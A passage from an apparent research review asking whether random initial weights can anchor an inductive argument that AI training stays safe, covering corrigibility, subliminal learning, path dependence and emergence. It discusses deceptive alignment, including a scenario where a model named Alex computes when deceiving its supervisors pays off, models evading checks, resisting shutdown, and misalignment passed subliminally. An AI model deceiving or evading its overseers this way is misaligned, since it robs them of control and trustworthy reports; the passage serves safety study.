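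Nayebi's guarantee also covers assistants that are only approximately optimal, but its bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the gap between the assistant's score and the best possible score. A random network scores very poorly, so the bound guarantees little or nothing about it.

Over several rounds, a corrigible assistant must also not reduce human control more than doing nothing would, and any assistant it creates must be corrigible too. A random network that can create assistants will sometimes do so by chance, and nothing ensures that they are any more corrigible than it is. The network meets most of these requirements if the software ignores invalid commands and valid commands are long enough that random output almost never produces one. It then almost never acts, so it still fails to pursue its task.

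No general test can decide whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility, so Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps in which the agent acts. Training may change the agent after those steps. A thorough check of a random network would therefore find noise throughout, but would not show how the network would behave after an update.

### A path that avoids the danger zone

The last candidate narrows k-safety to the training that the developers will carry out. A network has this property if that training procedure, started from that network, never reaches the danger zone of catastrophic models. If one network in the sequence has the property, the next must have it too, because the rest of the run is part of the same path. Because training draws random batches of data, a realistic version would require only that the run almost never reaches the danger zone.

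Control engineers use a similar idea, the invariant set, which a system never leaves once it is inside. Take a water tank that overflows when the level exceeds 10. Every minute, a pump and a drain change the level to

0.8 × (current level) + 1

give or take a disturbance of at most 0.5. If the level is 8 or less, the next level is at most 0.8 × 8 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.9. The levels from 0 to 8 are therefore an invariant set, and a tank that starts empty never overflows.

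Engineers often prove such a result with a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever it is unsafe. In the example, the function is the level minus 8. The function must also never go from zero or negative to positive as the system runs. Engineers can prove this without simulating every future by checking that no single step causes that change.

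The proof depends on facts about the pump and the drain. If the drain is blocked and the pump adds 1 unit every minute, the same empty tank overflows in 11 minutes. Similarly, the same random weights may be on a safe path when developers train them on clean data, and on an unsafe one when an attacker has poisoned the data.

This candidate therefore has the content that the others lack, but much of that content concerns the training procedure. It also can't be assumed as the base case, because assuming that the path from M_0 is safe means assuming that the whole run is safe. Hubinger's path conditions are an attempt to divide this claim into facts about single steps, as a barrier certificate would. Nobody has found a function that does this for the training of a large language model.

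Nayebi offers something similar for an assistant at work. A meter L between 0 and 1 records how much control humans have lost, and as long as the assistant behaves corrigibly, L is not expected to rise. Nayebi shows that the chance of L exceeding a level λ within T rounds is at most

exp(−λ²/2T)

This bound is weak. For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, it limits the chance only to 99.6%, and even over a single round it allows 67%. An invariant about averages can still leave a high chance of a bad outcome, so a developer would also need to limit how far each step could move the meter.

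### The basin of corrigibility

In Hubinger's scheme, an overseer pushes the network away from danger. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an induction in which much of this pressure comes from the agent's own preferences.

Christiano uses "corrigible" very broadly, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He expects an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences to be corrigible if the overseer wants it to be. When the overseer presses the button, such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it off, so it doesn't need a carefully chosen reward like c = 10 in the table.

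An agent that builds a successor would normally try to pass on its own preferences, including any mistakes in them, but a corrigible agent would try to pass on its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the successor to approximate them better. An agent that starts close enough to corrigibility should therefore become more corrigible, and Christiano calls the region where this happens a broad basin of attraction. He compares ordinary value alignment to walking on a balance beam, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

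Suppose an agent's picture of what its overseer wants has an error of 8, and building each successor adds an error of 1. If agents copy their own preferences, the error reaches 28 after 20 generations. If each agent also helps to remove half of the existing error, an error of e becomes e/2 + 1 in the next generation, so the sequence is 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 and so on, approaching 2. This works only while the agent still wants correction. If it stops wanting correction at an error of 10, an agent that starts at 12 is outside the basin.

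A random network does not represent its overseer and has no preference for representing it more accurately. It is outside the basin of attraction around corrigibility because it lacks this preference, which would move it toward corrigibility, however little it resists correction. Christiano hoped to use corrigibility as an inductive invariant for his amplification scheme, but a random network can't serve as the base case for that induction.

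An overseer-driven induction can start from random weights, at least in principle, because the training program makes every change during gradient descent and the network doesn't need to cooperate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* predicts that human involvement will be critical at the beginning. The two inductions could follow each other, with the overseer guiding the network until it has a preference for correction that can help guide later training. Random weights would then be the base case of the first induction only, and the second would need evidence that the network had entered the basin.

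In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, and doubts that corrigibility would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences. Harms considers corrigibility nearly unique among goals because it is useful but doesn't lead an agent to protect that goal from change. An almost corrigible AI should therefore assist its creators as they make it more corrigible. A random network doesn't resist modification either, but it can't help its developers identify what to fix.

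### Whether the basin holds

Christiano admits that the ravine is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would surely make it incorrigible, and developers would have to design their agents so that such changes are unlikely. He also grants that corrigibility learned from training may fail in unusual situations, so it can't protect against that kind of failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's coauthors, worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano disagrees because he thinks corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, and he doesn't expect the agent to consult it as an explicit principle.

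In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that the idea of a corrigibility basin makes gradual improvement look more reliable than it is. Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can see. After that, they can learn nothing more from lake tests and need a theory of how the ocean differs.

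Gillen expects that after an AI has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself, it will show goals that earlier tests couldn't reveal. For example, an AI might behave well by imagining what an overseer would approve of, but do this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. Once the AI knows more than any overseer, this habit no longer restrains it.

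A corrigible AI would want to report such a flaw, but it may not know about the flaw yet. Gillen thinks that for most of the important changes, the AI would have to speculate about its future behavior, as the developers do. If the developers notice something wrong, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it. This stops the visible behavior but doesn't show whether they have fixed the cause.

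Gillen agrees that better tests and interpretability would improve the odds somewhat, but concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail." Gillen bases this estimate on imagining AI designs and listing flaws that every test would miss, and recognizes that this exercise can mislead, since a person may dwell on implausible flaws or fail to think of real ones. The exercise gives good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it can't support so much confidence about systems whose workings nobody yet understands.

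One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, where the AI has begun to encounter a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen replied that many such changes would be sudden, because people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. The commenter answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the loss of religion as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to notice doubts and redirect them. The basin could therefore still help in some cases, but only if the AI's doubts are visible to the developers.

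The same commenter asked whether the argument assumed that the AI had no underlying corrigible motivation. Gillen replied that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption. Many different motivations would pass the same tests, so the AI is unlikely to start without flaws, and the process of improvement doesn't determine which flaws get fixed.

Another commenter defended the basin by arguing that an AI should treat corrections as evidence if it knows its goal is to serve someone's interests but doesn't fully know what those interests are. Even a very confident AI, the commenter argued, should look for a new explanation after about 30 bits of contrary evidence, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion coincidence. Gillen objected that such an agent stops being correctable once it has learned enough, whereas corrigibility is supposed to survive the designers' mistakes.

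Arbital supports Gillen's side with an example about an AI that wants to make people happy but is unsure what happiness is. If it considers only that people want opiates or that they want stimulants, their protests may lead it to switch drugs. It would still resist being turned off, because its list of possibilities is wrong and evidence about the two drugs can't correct the list. The commenter's AI would avoid this only if it could think of possibilities its designers left out.

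Harms also worries about very capable systems, because corrigibility relies on a person who can notice the AI's mistakes. Harms notes that a preschooler can't really check an adult's plans, even if the adult sincerely wants to be corrected. *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a corrigible AI would develop fairly naturally into a superintelligence that approximately shares human values. The person's checking would then matter less later on, but the argument starts from an AI that is already corrigible in Harms's sense.

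## What training carries over from the initial weights

The safety induction needs a property that random weights have and that training preserves. Mathematicians have found properties that fit this description exactly, but they concern only the sizes of weights. Trained networks also keep looser traces of their initial weights, some of which affect behavior.

### Quantities that training conserves

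Take a network with one input x, two weights a and b, and the output f(x) = abx. Suppose it should learn to output 1 when x is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope:

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b

db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

The rate of change of a² − b² is therefore

2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = −2ab(ab − 1) + 2ab(ab − 1) = 0

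so a² − b² never changes. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.05, the difference is 0.0075 throughout. Training ends when ab = 1, and the only positive numbers with that product whose squares differ by 0.0075 are a ≈ 1.002 and b ≈ 0.998. Anyone who knows the starting weights can work out the final ones without running the training.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved a general version for ReLU networks of any depth. For each hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights, for any training data and any differentiable loss. Where two layers have no activation function between them, it preserves a matrix of similar quantities. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) proved that, under mild conditions, two-layer linear and ReLU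 networks have no other independent conserved quantities.

These invariants can help prove results about training. Du and colleagues study gradient descent on the problem of writing one matrix as the product of two others. The two factors start out small and nearly balanced, and if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, they stay nearly balanced at every step. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, and Du and colleagues then show that training reaches the best possible solution. The safety induction would likewise show that a property of the initial weights holds at every training step.

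But the conserved quantities contain no information about what a network does. Doubling a and halving b leaves abx unchanged but changes a² − b². The right scaling factor can give a² − b² any value without changing the function. A ReLU unit can be rescaled the same way, because doubling its input doubles its output. An honest network and a deceptive one could therefore have the same conserved quantities.

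| Starting a, b | a² − b² | Final a, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.05 | 0.0075 | 1.002, 0.998 |
| −0.1, −0.05 | 0.0075 | −1.002, −0.998 |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 2.058, 0.486 |
| 100, 0 | 10,000 | 100.0000005, 0.01 |

All four runs end with the same function, f(x) = x. In larger networks, where many different functions fit the data, the conserved quantities can influence which function training finds. They can therefore affect behavior indirectly, but nobody has linked particular values of these quantities to good or bad behavior.

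They are also preserved only approximately in practice. In the example, a gradient descent step of size s multiplies a² − b² by 1 − s²(ab − 1)². With s = 0.1, the difference falls from 0.0075 to about 0.0060 by the end of training, and with s = 0.01 it falls by only about 2%. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) gives a general bound on this drift, and the bound grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size.

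Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drives the conserved quantities toward zero. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, disrupts conservation more. In numerical tests of a simplified Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when every layer has width one.

What gradient flow conserves also depends on the activation function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that feedforward layers with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, conserve nothing except constants. Attention layers and the SwiGLU layers common in recent language models do have conserved quantities under gradient flow. But developers usually train these models with Adam and weight decay, so exact conservation is unlikely even at the level of weights.

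### When the weights barely move

In the last row of the table, the output goes from 0 to *x* while *a* hardly changes and *b* changes by a hundredth. In the first row, the weights must grow tenfold and twentyfold to produce the same function.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls the first kind of behavior lazy training. A network trains lazily if it behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The tangent space version of the lottery ticket hypothesis is based on the same approximation. In lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values, but the function can change as much as the task requires. If 10,000 weights each move just enough to change the output by 0.0001, together they can change it by 1.

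*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that very wide networks train this way under the usual scaling of the initial weights. Their hidden representations, the internal activity that each input produces, also stay almost the same. The network mostly learns to use representations that the random weights already provide.

The starting weights then determine how each lesson spreads. With a squared-error loss, one small training step on an example x changes the output for another input x′ by about

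−(step size) × (error on x) × K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) is the dot product of two gradients, the gradient of the output at x and the gradient of the output at x′. In lazy training K hardly changes, so the initial weights settle how much a lesson about one input affects another. If K is zero between some input and every training example, the output for that input never changes. This is why the response to the trigger kept its random value in the earlier example with two weights.

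Some of the random network's harmless noise can survive training, but only on inputs that training has taught the network nothing about, so it is a poor basis for trusting the network on inputs it has learned to handle. As networks get wider, K approaches the same function for every random draw of the initial weights, so what carries over depends increasingly on the architecture and the scale of the weights, and little of it is specific to one random network.

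The networks people use mostly leave the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues compared standard and lazy training on widened image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. A ResNet reached 91.0% accuracy on new images with standard training and 56.7% with lazy training. VGG-11, another design, reached 89.7% and 61.7%, respectively. Both lazy networks did worse than a simpler method that used fixed random features and learned no representations, which had reached 84.2%.

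Good performance seems to depend on feature learning, in which the hidden representations adapt to the data. Developers can encourage this by making the network's initial output smaller, for example by scaling the last layer by 1/width instead of the usual 1/√width. The weights then have to move further to produce the right outputs.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) directly compares the representations of lazy and feature-learning networks trained on XOR, the task of determining whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The lazy networks kept high-dimensional random representations set by their initial weights, and they failed on a region of inputs left out of training. The feature-learning networks developed compact representations that ignored irrelevant inputs, and they handled the missing region correctly.

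Fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so whatever carries over comes from pretraining as well as from the random initialization.

### Directions that some architectures cannot easily learn

An untrained network can also have blind spots that last. Suppose a network averages two pixels and multiplies the result by a weight w:

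f(x₁, x₂) = w(x₁ + x₂)/2

The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 2w. Training can change w, but it can never make these two outputs differ. Unlike a² − b², this invariant concerns behavior.

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, propose that something similar but less strict holds for real architectures. For each architecture, they measure which changes in the input most affect the output, averaged over many random initializations. Their geometric invariance hypothesis is that training can alter a network's sensitivity mainly along directions where this average sensitivity is already high.

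The first experiment used points from two classes arranged as concentric circles. The circles lay in a plane inside a much higher-dimensional space, and the other dimensions contained only noise. A multilayer perceptron could learn to separate the circles in any plane. ResNet18, a much larger and more elaborate image network, seldom succeeded when the plane was chosen at random. It found the circular boundary from every initialization shown when the plane was favorable, but in an unfavorable plane it reduced its training loss by memorizing noise and failed on new points.

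Movahedi and colleagues then labeled photographs by their position along a single direction, and repeated the test with directions ranging from the most to the least favorable. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, but accuracy on new images still fell as the direction became less favorable. This happened with ResNet18, a vision transformer and an older convolutional network. The drop was sharper when the labeling rule was more complicated.

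The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and the invariance it describes is a matter of degree. Most of the tests on photographs used networks without the normalization layers that practical versions include. Within those limits, the experiments are good evidence that an untrained architecture can be used to predict what will be hard for a trained network to learn.

This could help with safety if a developer knew that a dangerous signal lay along one input direction, because an architecture that averaged that direction away could never respond to it. But the protection would come from the architecture, so every network built that way would have it, whatever its random weights. It also wouldn't help with deception in general, because a model can recognize its situation from ordinary text that it must read to do its job. And preventing a network from using a direction isn't reliably safe, since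 a ResNet that couldn't use the relevant direction relied on noise instead.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that shared starting weights can affect something closer to character. In subliminal learning, a student model trains on text from a teacher model and picks up a trait that the text never mentions.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design. The developers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982." They then fine-tune the student on the numbers alone. When later asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats with enthusiasm and a pun. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait was a love of owls, and the student's rate of choosing owls rose from 12% to more than 60%. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026),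 later work has found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way.

For example, suppose a network with input x and weights a, b and c has a main output abx and a side output acx. All three weights start at 1, so both outputs start at x.

1. The teacher trains until its main output is 4x. The side output plays no part in the loss, so c stays at 1. Since a and b start equal, the conservation law keeps them equal, and both rise to 2. The teacher's side output has become 2x.
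2. A student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the teacher's side output. Now b stays at 1, while a and c both rise to √2, or about 1.41.
3. The student's main output has gone from x to 1.41x. It has moved toward the teacher's 4x, although the student never saw the teacher's main output.
4. A second student starts with a = −1, b = 1 and c = −1. Its side output also starts at x, and training to match 2x takes a and c to −1.41. Its main output goes from −x to −1.41x, away from the teacher's.

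The transfer works for the first student because a plays the same role in both networks. Cloud and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common start by a small change T. At the start, the student's output for some input falls short of the teacher's by about g · T, where g is the gradient of the output for that input. With a squared-error loss, one training step of size s moves the student's weights by

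S = s(g · T)g

The dot product of the student's first step S and the teacher's change T is S · T = s(g · T)², which is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change for any input. If T came from a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also tends to reduce that loss and, to this approximation, can't increase it. The argument fails when the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student's error is then no longer g · T.

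Cloud and colleagues also tested the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits whose initial weights were random. They gave the teacher extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained the student only to match these outputs on images of random noise. The student correctly classified more than half of a set of real digits, though its training had included no digits or labels. This worked only if the student started from the same random weights as the teacher.

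With language models, the shared start is usually a pretrained base model. Cloud and colleagues reported that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as a random network that turns its bias into a slight change in the numbers. A student can recover the bias from that change only if its internal structure is nearly the same as the teacher's. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

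Draganov and colleagues later found that a similar effect, called phantom transfer, can cross between different base models, although other researchers attribute this to subtle clues in the meaning of the text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that transfer is strongest with a shared base model, but that there is decent evidence for some transfer without one.

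Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices, and the size of these additions is called the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained, and attributes it to LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* reports that Feng (2026) found the effect at every rank once the learning rate and the amount of data were tuned for each. The digit classifier and the proof don't depend on LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, though it may well determine how strong the effect is in a given language model.

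The teacher got its love of owls or its ability to read digits from its instructions or its training, not from the starting weights it shared with the student. The shared weights only ensured that an adjustment to one network would have much the same effect on the other, and a different random draw would presumably have worked as well if both networks had started from it. Because sharing starting weights is a relation between two networks, it can't be the invariant in an induction about one of them.

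Redwood Research's distillation strategy would train a weak or randomly initialized model on filtered outputs from a model that might be misaligned. Filters for suspicious content would not catch a subliminal signal in those outputs. A student with fresh random weights should be less exposed to that signal than one that shares the suspect model's base, so a random start may have an advantage here whether or not the random network is harmless.

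### Whether the start affects the result

In the abx example, the final weights retain information about the initial weights, but gradient flow reaches the same function, f(x) = x, from every starting point except those where a = −b, which lead to f(x) = 0. If large networks behaved like this, the base case of the safety induction would hardly matter, since training would produce the same kind of model from almost any starting point.

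In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses "low path dependence" to mean that training runs with similar data and methods end in essentially the same solution, whatever happens early on. Under high path dependence, such runs can produce very different models because of what each learned first. He treats these as two ends of a range and considers both quite possible, but leans slightly toward low path dependence.

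The clearest evidence for high path dependence comes from repeated runs that differ only in their random seed. Hubinger cites a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor," where the first sentence does not imply the second.

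This result is worrying for anyone who judges a model by its test scores, because models with nearly identical scores behaved very differently. It is weaker evidence about initialization, because all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random weights of a small new output layer and the order of the training examples. Hubinger also points to reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next, but there too the seed affects the agent's random choices as well as its initial weights.

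Some results, though, are the same almost every time. Hubinger says that if a network trains on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, and the colors are then swapped, it always sorts them by color rather than shape. He also cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exact method. That long period seems to make no difference to the method it finds.

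Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with a hypothetical procedure that draws random networks repeatedly and keeps only those that fit the training data. They found that the two methods have similar probabilities of producing a particular model. On this account, the distribution of random weights matters a great deal because it determines which solutions are common, while the particular network that training starts from matters little. If one in 1,000 of the random networks that fit the data were deceptive, roughly one training run in 1,000 would produce a deceptive model. Nobody can measure that fraction for a large language model, because a randomly drawn network would almost never fit the training data.

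If training had low path dependence, the final model's safety would depend on the data, the loss and the architecture. The random network would still be harmless, but that would have almost no influence on the outcome. One exception is when training starts from a pretrained model that is already deceptive, since training might leave it that way.

Practically every randomly initialized network is harmless, including those that training would turn into dangerous models. If training is highly path dependent, the starting weights could affect the kind of model that emerges, but harmlessness at the start can't explain why one seed leads to a good model and another to a bad one. A useful base case would need a property that the good seeds have and the bad ones lack, and no one has found one.

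Developers could still try to influence the path after training begins. If what a network learns early shapes everything that follows, a small correction early on might help more than a large one later. Unfortunately, Barnett expects an overseer to have the least to work with at that stage.

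## From a network that cannot do harm to one that would not

A random network is safe because it can't do anything, and developers train it to make it capable. If it is to stay safe, its safety must at some point in training start to depend on something else. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two kinds of reason. An inability argument is that an AI system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could but won't, because it robustly behaves as its developers intend. They expect developers to rely first on inability and later, as systems become more capable, on trustworthiness.

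An inability argument fits a random network almost perfectly. Apart from contrived cases, such as a network wired to a dangerous switch, a random network would stay harmless even if someone stole its weights or gave it free access to the internet. But the argument no longer applies once the network might have the ability in question. A network that has just learned to break into computers may have been unable to do so for 50,000 training steps, but that earlier inability is no evidence about whether it will do so now.

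### When checks of disposition have to be ready

The safety induction can still hold after this change of argument if it meets a handover condition. Checks of the network's disposition must be reliable by the step at which its inability to do harm is no longer certain, and they must stay reliable from then on.

The condition refers to certainty because developers can't rely on an inability they can't confirm. A network might really be harmless until step 45,000, but if tests can rule out dangerous abilities only up to step 40,000, the inability argument ends at 40,000. Here are two imaginary training runs of 100,000 steps each:

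| | Inability is certain until step | Checks are reliable from step | Steps covered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with an overlap | 40,000 | 30,000 | none |
| Run with a gap | 40,000 | 55,000 | 15,000 |

In the first run, both arguments apply for 10,000 steps. If a check at step 30,000 finds a bad disposition, the developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint before the network can act on it. They can also test the checks by training a copy of the network to have a bad disposition and seeing whether the checks detect it while the copy is still too weak to do harm.

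In the second run, the network may be capable of harm from step 40,000, and for the next 15,000 steps nobody can tell whether it would do any. By the time the checks are ready at step 55,000, it may have learned to evade them. A check that worked on every network, whatever its history, would still catch it. But Hubinger's basic oversight condition requires correct verdicts only about harmless models, and a check that meets only this condition might never become reliable for a network that turned harmful during those 15,000 steps. The safest response would be to stop training at step 40,000 until someone has developed a check that works on the network at that step.

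Hubinger's buffer condition is similar, but it is defined by regions that training crosses rather than by step numbers. The step numbers would also differ between kinds of harm, since a network could probably write malware long before it could resist being shut down. Developers planning a run would have to forecast these numbers. If each forecast could be wrong by 6,000 steps in either direction, the comfortable overlap in the first run could turn out to be a gap of 2,000 steps, because inability would be certain only until step 34,000 and the checks would be certain to work only from step 36,000.

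### Whether deception would first appear in a weak form

The handover would be easier if dangerous abilities arrived gradually and gave some warning. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra published a report about an imaginary model, Alex, that learns to do whatever earns a high score in training, including manipulating its human supervisors. One commenter on the report argued that gradient descent might never reach such a model from a random start:

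1. Gradient descent is a local search, which follows a nearly continuous path from a random program to one that scores well.
2. Any ability that a test can measure is, at least approximately, a continuous function of the weights.
3. The ability to manipulate people is one of these abilities. Before a skilled manipulator, training would therefore produce an incompetent one, which fools careless supervisors but not careful ones.
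4. Developers can make incompetent manipulation score worse than a random network does, for instance by staging opportunities to misbehave or by assigning careful supervisors at random.
5. Gradient descent then won't pass through the incompetent stage, so it won't reach the skilled one.

The commenter thought that continuous paths from a random network to a helpful one probably also exist, though they could be very hard to find. The fourth step requires a deliberate effort against manipulation, which the commenter said almost nobody was making at the time.

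Another reader questioned the second step because a continuous function can still rise extremely steeply. The reader expected this especially in models with memory, which do much of their learning outside gradient descent. The commenter agreed that the assumption was not safe enough to stake humanity's future on, but would have been very surprised if a single gradient step greatly increased a model's capabilities.

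A third participant accepted that capabilities grow continuously but pointed out that behavior can still change abruptly. In their scenario, Alex develops a general ability to plan for reward, considers deceiving its supervisors, and correctly concludes that it isn't yet good enough at deception, so it behaves well and keeps improving.

Suppose an honest answer earns 0 points, a successful deception earns 1, and a failed one costs 9. If a deception succeeds with probability p, the average score for an attempt is

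p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

At p = 0.5, each attempt loses 4 points on average, so training suppresses attempts. At p = 0.95, each attempt gains half a point on average. p can keep rising without any attempts, because some of Alex's useful work, such as clearing up people's misconceptions about science, requires understanding people. When p passes 0.9, Alex starts to deceive its supervisors and is already good at it, though nobody has seen it manipulate people incompetently first. A harsher penalty would only delay the change. If a failed deception lost 99 points, the threshold would be 99%.

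This scenario depends on Alex wanting reward and judging its own skill well, and its proposer was unsure whether Alex would want reward. Training that punished early attempts might instead have made Alex honest. Until p reaches the threshold, an honest Alex and a cautious one would behave the same way, so only a check of why Alex behaves as it does could distinguish them. The proposer thought the best time for such a check was while Alex was still considering deception and rejecting it as too risky.

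### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

There is a good deal of evidence that some abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning tasks, on which models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and well above chance after that.

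Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump could be a mirage created by the metric. Suppose a test gives credit only when all 20 tokens of an answer are right, and each token is right independently of the others:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the left column and seems to gain a new ability in the right one. Any test that turns a continuous score into pass or fail can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a score that rises smoothly past a threshold.

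For safety, though, the right column may be the one that matters. A break-in that takes 20 steps fails if any step is wrong, so the danger really does rise from about 1% to 82% while skill at each step improves only modestly. The smooth measure is still useful as a warning, but only to developers who know in advance which steps to measure.

*From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds under different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and if it corresponds to a change in the model's mechanism. Some jumps in performance survive a change of metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, and found that performance on certain tasks began to improve only when the loss fell below a threshold. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that using continuous metrics could not remove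 this threshold.

Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, text earlier in the prompt improved the models' predictions by less than 0.15 nats.

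### What checkpoints show about new abilities

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such a change in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints for each run. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability it gave the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so the jump can't be an artifact of a pass-or-fail metric.

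The timing depended on the seed. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes (160 million and 410 million parameters) did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. So if an ability was absent at step 40,000 in one run, a developer can't safely assume it will be absent at that step in a later run.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. They took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (separate attention units) from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability. The earlier model already had nearly everything it needed, although a behavioral test would have found almost no sign of the ability. But the transplanted patterns came from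 the later model, so the method can't predict an ability before it appears.

Another of their experiments helps explain why learning can be so abrupt. Each bit the network had to predict depended on whether an odd number of three particular earlier bits were 1. A network that attends to only two of the three does no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the right attention pattern for another bit. When the researchers biased attention toward the right patterns, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

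This is a problem for the continuity argument, because the weights changed in small steps but the ability had no weak form that anyone could have observed. Deception probably does have a weak form, since a clumsy lie sometimes works. But some of its components could lack one, such as recognizing a test from several clues that mean little separately.

An overseer who looks inside the network may get an earlier warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied the same kind of copying ability, which depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, this component was well developed after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could still hardly copy, and by the next public checkpoint they copied well. In OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the component was present at 1 billion tokens, but the model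 could not yet copy.

Howe also trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned to copy at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400, and the component gave a median warning of 975 steps. Runs in which the component formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The slight improvement in behavior before the jump was essentially unrelated to when the jump occurred. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

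Inspecting the internals of these small models was a much better way to forecast that they would learn to copy than testing their behavior. But the component can also form for other reasons. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the preceding token was useful on its own, and the method falsely predicted copying in all ten runs where copying could not develop. Requiring a behavioral sign as well eliminated these false alarms. The method works because researchers already understand how these models copy. They have no comparable account of how a large model would come to deceive, so they don't know which component to watch for.

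### When dispositions become measurable

These results concern when a network becomes able to do harm. The handover condition also depends on when the network first has a disposition that can be checked, and the evidence suggests this happens earlier in training than Barnett's doubts about overseeing a nearly random network might imply.

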